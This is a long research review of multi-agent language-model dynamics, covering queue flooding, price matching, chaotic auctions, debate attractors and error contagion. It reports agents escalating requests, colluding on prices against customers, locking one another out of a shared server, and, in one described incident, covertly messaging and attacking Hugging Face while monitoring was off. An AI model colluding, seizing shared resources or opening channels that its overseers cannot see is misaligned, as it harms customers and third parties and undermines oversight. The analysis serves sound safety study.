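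Similar behaviour does more damage when the agents also compete for a resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent's requests reduced the others' chances, which gave the others a reason to ask more often. Anthropic gives figures for only one run, so it is unclear how often requests escalate this far.

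*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that variety among agents can help or hurt, depending on how many of them a shared resource can serve. Seven agents running small language models from three families repeatedly decided whether to request a scarce resource. When the resource could serve more than about half of them, a varied population that learned from its results almost never overloaded it. When it could serve fewer, the varied population overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging points should run identical, cheap software.

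The comparison does not fully support that advice. Johnson calculated the simplest population's results by assuming that identical agents choose independently and at random, each requesting the resource with a probability equal to the share of agents it can serve. Identical agents that learned from results did worst when the resource was scarce. Both findings support independent choices, but cars with identical software would choose independently only if each used its own random numbers.

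### When agents share code or a market

Anthropic's game-building experiment also compared groups of different sizes, from 10 to 80 agents. Each group worked for 12 hours with a shared forum and code repository. The researchers measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main version of the game, and how much agents wrote in each other's files.

The share of changes that were merged fell as groups of agents grew, steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups create more chances for two agents to edit the same code, even if nobody has told them to work together.

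Newer models merged most of their changes even in large groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by having agents keep to their own files, which removes the coupling that caused the conflicts. This is close to Simon's advice, though nobody had told the agents to divide the work that way. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a good deal of code and merged most of its changes. Every model built poor games, so a high merge rate shows that the agents avoided conflict but is little evidence of the quality of their work.

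Anthropic also varied the designed organisation. Some groups chose their own teams, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. These differences had little effect on the games. If the designed connections had decided the outcome, changing them should have made more difference, though all the games may have been too poor to show one.

A market connects agents through prices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public price list. The result was steady, but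 at the customers' expense. It is hard to tell how much of the matching came from reading the list and how much from copies of one model reaching the same idea separately.

Price coupling can produce much less orderly behaviour in theory. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) studied programs that bid for advertising space on behalf of companies. Each program tries to get as much value as possible while keeping a required ratio of value to spending. Each bid is a valuation multiplied by a number that the program applies to all its valuations and adjusts as results come in. The winner of each auction pays the second-highest bid, so every program's costs depend on its competitors' multipliers.

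Earlier researchers had shown that these multipliers may never settle, but the patterns they found were regular enough to forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a suitable set of bidders, items and minimum prices can imitate a wide class of nonlinear systems to any desired accuracy. One of these is Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit that behaves chaotically. When they simulated the resulting auctions, the Lyapunov exponent was positive, a sign of chaos.

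If the programs update in steps, two bidders and two items are enough for chaos. The proofs connect the auctions to known equations, including the logistic map and the Ricker model of animal populations. The Ricker model is

x(t+1) = x(t)e^(r(1 − x(t))).

Near the fixed point at x = 1, each step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − r. When r = 2.5, the factor is −1.5, the same as for the room controller that overreacted. But x ends up in a cycle instead of swinging ever more widely. Many values of r above about 2.7 give chaos. In the auctions, a larger r corresponds to a larger learning rate, which is how strongly a program changes its multiplier after each result.

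As in the two-server model, the trouble comes from agents that react too strongly to outdated information. The proofs show that chaos is possible, but not that real advertising auctions are chaotic. The continuous-time proof requires a specially constructed market, and the two-bidder proof requires a large learning rate. A company that runs an advertising auction could reduce the risk by limiting how far bids can change at each step.

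### Agents with conflicting instructions

Three agents can be enough to cause serious instability if they share a machine and have conflicting tasks. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, for up to four hours per run.

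All the models soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They began to undo one another's work and protect their own, and some locked others out of the server. Each agent's defence looked like an attack to the others, so the conflict escalated in the same way that deviations grow when two modules reinforce each other.

The outcome depended strongly on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. The newer Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. They worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, and many cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked out the others and then reversed this before the truce, so a peaceful ending does not mean that no harm occurred along the way.

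These results only partly support the fourth view. As the view would predict, the conflict arose from a connection that nobody had planned as a way for the agents to interact. But the connection was the same for every model and the outcomes were very different, so how the modules responded mattered at least as much. Agents also arranged truces by leaving messages in the shared code, so an undesigned channel can help a system settle as well as disturb it.

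### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged large numbers of messages during a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson discusses the incident in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and some used findings that others had shared. The design included no connections between the agents, so an analysis based on it would have treated each agent separately.

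OpenAI once cleared the channel without knowing it existed, and the agents eventually set it up again. In most of the mathematics above, the connections are fixed and only the states of the modules change. Here the agents' behaviour created the connections, so removing them once did not return the system to its designed form.

Anderson is cautious about how much difference the messages made. The agents probably wouldn't have found the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the channel may have reinforced a tendency they already shared. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse such work. The incident shows that agents can create their own coupling, but it's weak evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary use.

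Anderson also describes how agents could misbehave together without exchanging messages. If many agents read the same website or work on the same company's code, something in it could trigger the same bad behaviour in all of them at once. Blocking communication between agents would not prevent this. Anderson recommends that the systems monitoring agents run different models from the agents, ideally from a different family, because a copy of the agents' model might fail for the same reason.

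### Can designers find the missing connections?

A control engineer could reply that these cases need a better diagram but no change to the theory. The model of the two servers supports this, since its stability condition is ordinary once the servers are included as a connection. The engineer could then use the result to choose a safe delay or limit how often each agent may switch. A similar limit on requests would have prevented the worst of the flooding in Anthropic's job queue, whatever the agents preferred.

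This works for resources that designers know the modules share. It is harder to apply to similarities that come from training, because there may be no interface where they can be measured or limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* treats much of this as unsolved. Its open questions include how the number of agents, their objectives and their environment cause destabilising dynamics, and which network structures are fragile. It lists correlated failures separately, along with the question of whether agents that learn from data generated by other agents acquire the same weaknesses.

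The course also suggests using game theory when a few agents have a lot at stake in each interaction, and complex systems theory when there are very many interactions that may each matter little. By that rule, game theory fits the three agents on one server, and complex systems theory fits the two million requests. Both analyses require first knowing which agents affect one another.

One way to detect undesigned connections is to change one module's behaviour and see whether any module without a designed connection to it also changes. Detecting the effects of shared origins requires a different test, such as giving agents identical inputs and then different ones, as Ezaki and colleagues did. Both tests can detect only coupling that is present during the test. Anderson notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have looked for other agents mainly after getting stuck, so a test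 on easier tasks might have found no connection.

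## Do language models in conversation settle or diverge?

When two language models talk, each model's messages become part of the other's input, so the conversation is a loop of the kind the theories above describe. Researchers have run enough of these conversations to compare the theories with results.

### What each side expects

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* supports the expectation that agents settle. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes discussions among agents with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for groups of people. Each agent's next belief is a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and the current beliefs of others. With two agents and weights chosen for illustration,

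b₁(t+1) = 0.2s₁ + 0.4b₁(t) + 0.4b₂(t)

b₂(t+1) = 0.2s₂ + 0.4b₂(t) + 0.4b₁(t),

where s₁ and s₂ are the initial beliefs. If the first agent starts certain that an option is right (s₁ = 1) and the second certain that it is wrong (s₂ = 0), they settle at 0.6 and 0.4. The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0, so disturbances die out. Lowering s₁ to 0.99 changes the final beliefs by only 0.006 and 0.004, so nearly identical discussions end nearly identically.

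*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) argues that the classical models cannot reproduce how language models deliberate, and gives each agent a hidden belief that keeps pulling on it. It too finds that discussions settle, within the range of these hidden beliefs.

Conversations between language models might instead diverge, because a model chooses one token at a time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight change in the input can change which one it chooses. Later agents read a different word and may respond differently, so two conversations that began almost alike could end far apart.

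Conversations between language models can both settle and diverge. In a chaotic system, similar starting states diverge but stay within the same attractor, and a system with several attractors can settle every time but not always in the same place. Experiments therefore need to measure both where conversations end up and whether similar conversations stay similar.

### Paraphrases, loops and debates

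The simplest case is a model that reads only its own output. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which repeatedly paraphrased text settled into a stable cycle of two versions, each rewritten as the other. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the way next-word prediction reinforces itself. Paraphrasing favours settling, though, because every version has to keep the same meaning.

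Random choice can break such a cycle. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature determines how often it picks a token without the highest score. Farid found that when small open models were stuck repeating themselves, their chance of escape at each token was roughly proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature and Δ is the repeated token's lead over its best competitor. If the chance equals e^(−Δ/T), a model that writes N tokens should escape about once when N × e^(−Δ/T) = 1, or T = Δ/ln N. With a lead of 5, this temperature is 0.72 for a thousand tokens and 0.43 for a hundred thousand. A loop that looks permanent in a short test may therefore end in a longer run, although Farid also found that the lead grows for a while as the loop repeats.

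To study open-ended conversation, Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one agent arguing for and the other against. Seven models debated copies of themselves and, in 17 pairings, one another. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for ten turns. They converted every response into a list of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the debates ended.

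When models debated themselves, each model's conversations tended to end in a region specific to that model. Some settings repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places each time, and the regions still appeared when neither agent had a side to defend. This is good evidence that the model affects where a conversation goes.

The evidence that the regions are separate is weaker than it appears. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own responses. They get ratios from 1.50 to 4.08 and take anything above one as a sign of separation. But this ratio cannot be below one, because the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group plus the average squared distance of the second group's points from the first group's centre. The ratio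 is therefore one plus a second ratio, which their appendix reports. For four of the eight models, the second ratio is below one, which means that the final responses of the nearest other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, are on average closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own responses are.

They also conclude that the model matters more than the topic. But they first subtracted each topic's average, which removes much of the difference between topics, so the comparison favours the model.

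An attractor should also make conversations with different starting points converge. By the last turn, responses on different topics had become more alike for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but less alike for the other five models. The debates may have been too short for those five to converge, or each may have a broad region in which different topics settle at different points.

When different models debated, the distance between their final responses was on average 23.6 per cent smaller than when each debated itself. Often one model moved further towards its partner than the other did. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would have alone and 1 means that it reaches its partner's position, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. The models also moved away from the line between the two positions, by about 80 per cent of that line's length, so a forecast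 that each would end on the line would usually be wrong by a wide margin.

Ko and Geiping then had another model rate the style of the responses. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself much more than the other models did, and its partners began to do the same. Ko and Geiping also mention a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words.

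### Agreeing on a word

The clearest evidence of settling comes from a much simpler task, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, each of which remembered its last five interactions. They used tables of how likely a model is to choose either word, given each possible memory, instead of running a language model for each agent. Flint and colleagues had extracted these tables from four models, and earlier tests had shown that the tables closely reproduce the live models' behavior.

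The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four network topologies, usually with 1,000 runs of each combination. A population counted as having reached consensus when more than 98 per cent of recent interactions succeeded. Populations of GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agreed fastest when any agent could meet any other, followed by a network with a few highly connected hubs, then one with more even connections, and finally one in which every agent had exactly four neighbours. Llama 3.1 70B did not follow this order.

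The number of connections explains much of the difference. With four neighbours per agent, QwQ populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected ones, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 they took almost the same time.

Sparse connections sometimes helped populations agree. Fully connected Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", but those with four neighbours per agent agreed in every run, usually within about 80 rounds. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each interaction, the populations no longer agreed. Lasting contact with the same few neighbours was therefore necessary, probably because it lets small groups agree first. Llama populations almost never agreed on "more" or "less", whatever the network.

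The winning word was usually predictable. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair where every run reached consensus, the usual winner was the same on all networks. GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" was an exception. With 10,000 fully connected agents, "she" always won, but when each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 95 per cent of the time. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that the size of the group can matter too.

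Passaro and colleagues also tested how hard it is to displace an established word. They replaced some of the 10,000 agents with ones that always used the other word, and found the smallest share that changed the population's choice in at least half of the runs. On the network with hubs, the median share was about 3 per cent when these committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections. On the more even network, the corresponding medians were 6, 13 and 15 per cent.

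When committed agents were placed at random, fully connected populations of GPT-4o and Phi-4 were the hardest to change. To overturn Phi-4's preferred word, committed agents had to make up 29 per cent of a fully connected population, but only 13 per cent of one with four neighbours per agent. For Llama's preferred words, fully connected populations were the easiest to change. Some Llama populations abandoned an established word without any committed agents, so their initial agreement was not an attractor.

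Each agent chooses at random, but in a large population the individual variations average out, so the outcome is mostly steady. Each agent's state is a memory of two words. Ordinary conversation has far more possible states, so the results are better evidence about how topology affects agreement than about what agents will do when they argue.

### Committees that reach different decisions

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five agents that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. The agents choose among three options, such as three health insurance systems. In each round, every agent reads up to 15 recent arguments and a table of the others' current views. It then writes an argument and states its preferences by giving the options weights that sum to 1.

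In the latest version of the study, all five agents run Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and always choose the highest-scoring token. Rerunning the whole discussion with the same input produces an identical discussion. The researchers then reworded the policy question in 20 ways, checked by hand that the meaning had not changed, and gave each wording to the agents, who reached different decisions for different wordings.

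Fragility here is one minus the share of wordings that lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60 means that only 8 of the 20 wordings led to the most common decision. The three options in each question are meant to be about equally attractive, so the committees may start close to a boundary between decisions. A question with an obviously better answer would probably give steadier results.

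To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each round and measure the distance between these averages for every pair of runs. D(t) is the mean of those distances in round t. If D(t) grew as e^(λt), its natural logarithm would follow a straight line with slope λ, so they fit a line to the logarithm of D(t) for rounds 3 to 20 and use its slope as the estimate.

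The first version of the study mainly compared repeated runs of the same question, although a smaller test compared six wordings of one question. Most committees used GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's online service with the temperature at zero. Runs still differed, because calculations on the company's servers can vary slightly. The table shows that version's results for the health insurance question. In the committees with roles, one agent was chair and the others spoke for welfare, rights, equity or security.

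| Committee | Estimated exponent | Growth of the gap from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Multiplying each exponent by 17 rounds gives the growth figures. Roles and mixed models each made the runs diverge faster, but their combined effect was not the sum of the two.

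The effect of roles depends heavily on the question. Across the twelve questions in Shimao and colleagues' table, roles raised the exponent of single-model committees in six and lowered it in the other six. The effect of mixing models is hard to separate from the choice of models. On a question about immigration, a committee of five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents without roles had an exponent of 0.0693, compared with 0.0045 for GPT-4.1 mini. Since the mixed committees included Gemini, some of their divergence may come from Gemini itself rather than from mixing models.

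Two changes to the design made the runs more alike. Removing the chair's special instructions in the immigration question lowered the exponent from 0.0838 to 0.0304. All 20 runs then reached the same decision, whereas 45 per cent had departed from the most common decision before the change. Shortening the agents' memory from 15 arguments to 3 lowered the exponent in all four questions tested. This is consistent with the theories that link instability to feedback, but the researchers have not yet tested whether steadier committees make better decisions.

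### Why a growing gap is not proof of chaos

A straight-line fit gives a positive slope for many kinds of growth that aren't exponential. Suppose each run drifts at random from the same starting point and small differences don't tend to grow. The typical gap is then proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fit over rounds 3 to 20 gives an exponent of about 0.05. If the runs drift steadily in different directions, the gap is proportional to the number of rounds and the fit gives about 0.10. No exponent in the table is larger than that.

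Shimao and colleagues tested whether the trend on the immigration question could be due to chance by shuffling the order of the rounds 2,000 times. The slope in the original order was far larger than almost all of the shuffled slopes. This rules out a gap with no trend, but it doesn't rule out random drift, which also produces a trend.

Even exponential growth in the gap between two runs would not be enough to show chaos, because a system with two stable fixed points can produce it for a while. Let y be a committee's leaning, positive for one option and negative for the other. Each round multiplies y by 1.5 until it reaches 1 or −1, where it stays. Committees that start at 0.01 and −0.01 reach opposite decisions after 12 rounds. The gap between them grows by half in every round but the last, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4, and then stops growing. Committees that start at 0.30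 and 0.32 reach the same decision. The system is sensitive to small differences near y = 0 and stable elsewhere, so it is not chaotic.

Some of the committees' behaviour resembles this example. On the immigration question with roles, a majority usually formed by the second round, but 10 to 20 per cent of runs never had a stable majority. A longer experiment could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the preferences in each run stop changing.

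The Lyapunov exponent is also hard to define for text, because it describes infinitely small differences and two different texts differ by at least one token. Researchers can calculate it when a system's state is a list of numbers, and *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* does so for language models that repeatedly use the same layers. A deterministic committee with limited memory and message length has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, like one of Kauffman's networks. Shimao and colleagues call their exponent an instability index and do not present it as proof of chaos in the strict sense.

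### Random choice and sensitivity

Runs can also differ because of randomness alone, without any sensitivity to the input. An agent that ignores the question and flips a coin will give different answers from run to run, but changing the question has no effect on how it answers. To distinguish randomness from sensitivity, researchers can remove the randomness before changing the input, as Shimao and colleagues did in the latest version of their work. They could also give both runs the same random numbers. Two runs of the coin-flipping agent would then always agree, even on different questions, but runs of a sensitive agent could still diverge.

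When two tokens have almost equal scores, random sampling or a small change in the model's calculations can easily change which one it picks. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the first token's logit is higher by 1, a model at a temperature of 0.1 picks the second about once in 22,000 times. If the first is higher by only 0.01, the model picks the second 48 per cent of the time. At a temperature of zero it always picks the token with the higher logit, but a tiny change in its internal calculations could reverse a difference of 0.01.

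Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for such close choices in committees running Qwen2.5-7B. After confirming that an unaltered run could be repeated exactly, they altered the model's internal numbers while it chose one token and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The tokens changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 per cent) at close choices and in none of 2,560 trials at clear choices. Some of the alterations were large, and the figure for close choices falls to 3.7 per cent without the two largest sizes.

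The researchers then continued the discussion after 15 of the changes that had altered the text. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only four, three of which ended with a different final decision. A different word can therefore persist in the record without affecting the decision. The researchers had selected these 15 cases, so the results do not show how often wording changes affect preferences or decisions in ordinary use. The study also did not compare the committee with a single agent working alone, so it does not establish whether the committee makes such changes larger.

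### Two copies that behave differently together

Some conversations settle into behaviour that neither model shows alone. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the one-way version, the receiver read the sender's messages but the sender did not read the replies. They ran each arrangement ten times, for 200 rounds each time. A program sorted the outputs into failed attempts, a category called D, and everything else.

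At a temperature of 0.01, about 4 per cent of a copy's outputs belonged to D when it worked alone. The sender stayed near that level, but the receiver rose to about 25 per cent. Since the sender almost never produced D outputs, the receiver was not simply copying them. When the copies swapped roles, the new receiver showed the increase instead. When both copies read each other's messages, both produced many D outputs.

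The receiver's share of D outputs was 21 percentage points above the sender's. The difference was 22 points when the receiver got recorded messages from a third copy, and 3 points when it got more of its own earlier text. The change therefore did not depend on a live exchange. It doesn't require instability either, because a stable module given a constant input also settles away from its usual resting point, as in the chain of ten modules.

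Li and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an AI moves between failure and other output, and between other output and D. Let λ and c be the chances per round of leaving failure and returning to it, and μ and d the chances of entering D and leaving it. In the long run, the share of D outputs is

(μ/d) / (1 + c/λ + μ/d).

Incoming messages raise λ and μ, so failures become rarer and D outputs more common. The system is then random from round to round, but its long-run shares settle. Matching three shares is a weak test of this explanation, because these chances can be chosen to reproduce any three shares.

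The order of messages can also matter. The researchers asked GPT-2 five fixed questions, four about causing harm and one about whether vaccines are bad. GPT-2 answered that vaccines are bad when that question came last, but that they are good when it came first. This was a single example in each order, but it shows how a model's own earlier answers can affect later ones.

These results may not apply to current systems. The version of GPT-2 used has only 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was not trained to follow instructions. D is a category defined by computer code, and its definition is in a supplement rather than the main paper, so a rise from 4 to 25 per cent should not be read as a rise in harmful behaviour. The receiver's rate of failing to produce an output was also 60 percentage points lower than the sender's. This gave the receiver more chances to produce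 text of any kind, although Li and colleagues report that the difference in D remains when they exclude failures.

### A settled style and an unsettled decision

One conversation can settle in some respects and diverge in others. Suppose the two committees in the example above also differ in writing style, and this difference halves every round. After 12 rounds, it is about one four-thousandth of its original size, but the committees have reached opposite decisions. A measure based mainly on style would show them converging.

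In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's responses as a supporter became similar to its responses as an opponent by their numerical measure, but its stances in the two roles remained different. GPT agents sometimes moved towards the side they were supposed to oppose. The measured similarity of responses is therefore a poor basis for forecasting what the agents will recommend.

A committee can also reach the same decision every time even when its agents' words vary. Shimao and colleagues ran a committee without roles 20 times on the immigration question, at a temperature of 0.7, so the agents chose some of their words at random. All 20 runs reached the same decision.

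## Do more connections between agents spread errors or correct them?

A message from one agent to another can carry a mistake or the information needed to correct one, so extra links could make a team more or less reliable. Models that include only the spread of mistakes predict that sparse networks are more reliable than dense ones, while models that include only the spread of useful information predict the opposite. Most experiments have measured only one of these effects at a time.

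### Errors as infections

An error cascade is the spread of one module's mistake to others that reuse its output. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of infectious disease to describe such cascades. It follows a single false claim through a team. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. A message from an agent that relies on the claim persuades each reader with probability β, and an agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ per round. Then

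s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))(1 − Π_j(1 − βs_j(t))),

where the product covers the agents whose messages agent i reads. It gives the chance that none of those messages persuades the agent. With β = 0.2, an agent that reads two others, both relying on the claim, adopts it with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

While the claim is rare, the chances of adopting it from different messages simply add up, and the equation becomes linear. The expected number of agents relying on the claim then changes in the long run by a factor of about

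1 − δ + βρ

per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix that records which agent reads which. The claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ and dies out if βρ is smaller.

In a team of six agents with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the claim spreads if every agent reads every other, because ρ is 5 and the factor is 1.5. It dies out in a ring, where each agent reads its two neighbours (ρ = 2, factor 0.9), and in a star (ρ = √5 ≈ 2.24, factor 0.95). In the fully connected team, growth slows as fewer agents remain to be persuaded, and the model levels off with each agent relying on the claim about 41 per cent of the time. That figure is an average, and a real team of six could still lose the claim by chance.

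The threshold is of little use for predicting the first few rounds. If the claim starts at the centre of the star, after one round the centre still relies on it with probability 0.5, and each of the five outer agents relies on it with probability 0.2. The expected number of agents relying on it therefore rises from 1 to 1.5 in that round and then declines. If the claim starts at an outer agent, the expected number falls to 0.7 in the first round.

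### How well the threshold has been tested

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted another agent as infected when its output contained that exact codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology and chose the β and δ that best reproduced the average share of infected agents. The table shows the results, along with the spectral radius calculated from their network definitions.

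| Network of five agents | β | δ | Spectral radius | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.73 | 82% |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

(The researchers drew the return links at random, so the radius in the third row depends on the draw.)

The estimated recovery rate is close to zero everywhere, so the experiment barely tests the threshold. In the complete graph, any β above about 0.006 would have let the codeword spread. A proper test would need some networks above the threshold and some below it.

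The method also made recovery hard to detect. The codeword was random, so the agents had no mistake to notice. Once every agent in a trial was infected, the researchers counted them all as infected for the remaining rounds, even if some would have stopped repeating the codeword. Separately, each fit has two adjustable parameters but only four data points.

The one-way chain, which the paper calls the layered topology, is a more serious problem for the threshold. Each agent sends messages only to the next one, so the chain has no loops and its spectral radius is zero. The threshold therefore predicts that an error cannot spread, but the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents.

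This follows from the full equation. If the first agent never drops the claim, the second agent's probability s settles where losses balance gains, δs = β(1 − s), which gives s = β/(β + δ). With the fitted values for the chain, s is 99.5 per cent for the second agent and practically the same for every later one. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, it is 29 per cent for the second agent, 10 per cent for the third and 4 per cent for the fourth. In a long chain, a persistent error survives if β is greater than δ and fades if it is smaller.

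As in the earlier chain of ten modules, the spectral radius doesn't show how far an error spreads while its source persists. The ratio β/δ is therefore more informative for a developer of an agent pipeline.

Xie and colleagues also planted a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tested teams of three or four agents built with six widely used software frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, where the agents formed a chain, 89 per cent did on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but the error still spread.

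Topology affected how fast the error spread. In the teams where everyone read everything, it reached all the agents within three messages, while in the chains it advanced one agent at a time. The final shares were too close to 100 per cent to show whether topology also affected how far the error would spread. The notice also stayed in the first agent's instructions, which made the error persistent, and even a chain passes on persistent errors of this kind.

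Where the error entered mattered far more. In the two frameworks arranged as stars, an error at the centre infected the whole team. An error that started with an outer agent produced an infection rate of only 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. Each star had the same number of links in both tests, so density cannot explain the difference. The central agent usually did not pass on what an outer agent sent it, but the outer agents accepted what the central agent sent them.

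### Links that carry corrections

In this model, a link between agents can only spread errors. Each agent recovers on its own, and reading another agent's correct answer never helps. That is a strange assumption for teams that include reviewers, and experiments on chains suggest it is wrong.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which one agent wrote about a subject such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, and one or two others revised the text in turn. They split each version into single claims and scored how poorly supported the claims were, from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, meaning the claims became better supported. But factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

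The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the agents ran different models. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment equals the first agents' average to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the third agents' average. Each model therefore seems to have had the same position in every chain. Part of the fall from 0.42 to 0.27 may be because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

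The researchers also changed the order of the models, which helps separate the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote the first version. Factual accuracy was about the same in both positions. Revision therefore probably removed some unsupported claims, though fewer than the main result suggests.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They classified 35 per cent of the cases as corrections, 19 per cent as claims that became less wrong, and 7 per cent as claims that became worse. Another 11 per cent disappeared, and in 4 per cent a later agent spoiled or removed a correct claim. These losses help explain why accuracy fell along with the number of unsupported claims.

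We can add corrections to the contagion model by giving each neighbour that does not rely on the claim a probability γ of persuading an agent to drop it. Suppose there are again six agents, with β = 0.05 and δ = 0.15, and one of them makes a mistake. Without corrections from neighbours, the expected number of mistaken agents after one round is 0.85 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.10 in the complete graph and 0.85 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.95 in the ring, so the ring is safer.

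With γ = 0.2, the first agent keeps its mistake only if neither its own checks nor any neighbour corrects it. The expected number is 0.85 × 0.8⁵ + 0.25 = 0.53 in the complete graph and 0.85 × 0.8² + 0.10 = 0.64 in the ring, so the complete graph now removes the mistake faster. Whether extra links help therefore depends on whether corrections are more persuasive than mistakes. Corrections should be more persuasive when an agent can check them, for example by running a test or following a proof. A plausible notice about a data source gives agents much less to check.

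Dense links can also protect a mistake that most agents already share. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, fully connected populations of two models were the hardest to move away from an established word. The pressure to keep it would have been just as strong if the word had been wrong.

Timing may also matter. Xie and colleagues argue that a late correction is harder because later work builds on the mistake. The agents had produced one round of output based on the error when the researchers intervened at step 2, and an average of 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. These figures count the errors that had accumulated before the correction, but they don't measure whether the agents were less likely to accept it.

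### More opinions and more exposure

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated both the benefit and the danger of links. To calculate the benefit, they assumed that each agent has its own opinion, which is correct with probability p, and takes a majority vote of that opinion and its neighbours' opinions. If p is 0.65, an agent in a ring counts three votes and is right 72 per cent of the time. In a complete graph of six agents, it counts six votes and is right 76 per cent of the time. Six votes are no better than five because an even number of votes can tie.

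For the danger, they used a contagion model with four states. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be asserting it, or may have rejected it. Let q be the probability that an agent that receives the claim goes on to assert it, and let τ be the average number of times that an agent asserting the claim exposes each neighbour to it before being corrected. If every agent has k neighbours, each agent that asserts the claim leads on average to

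qτk

others asserting it. The claim spreads if this number is greater than one. If accuracy requires at least k* neighbours, a suitable network in which all links run both ways can exist only when qτk* is below one.

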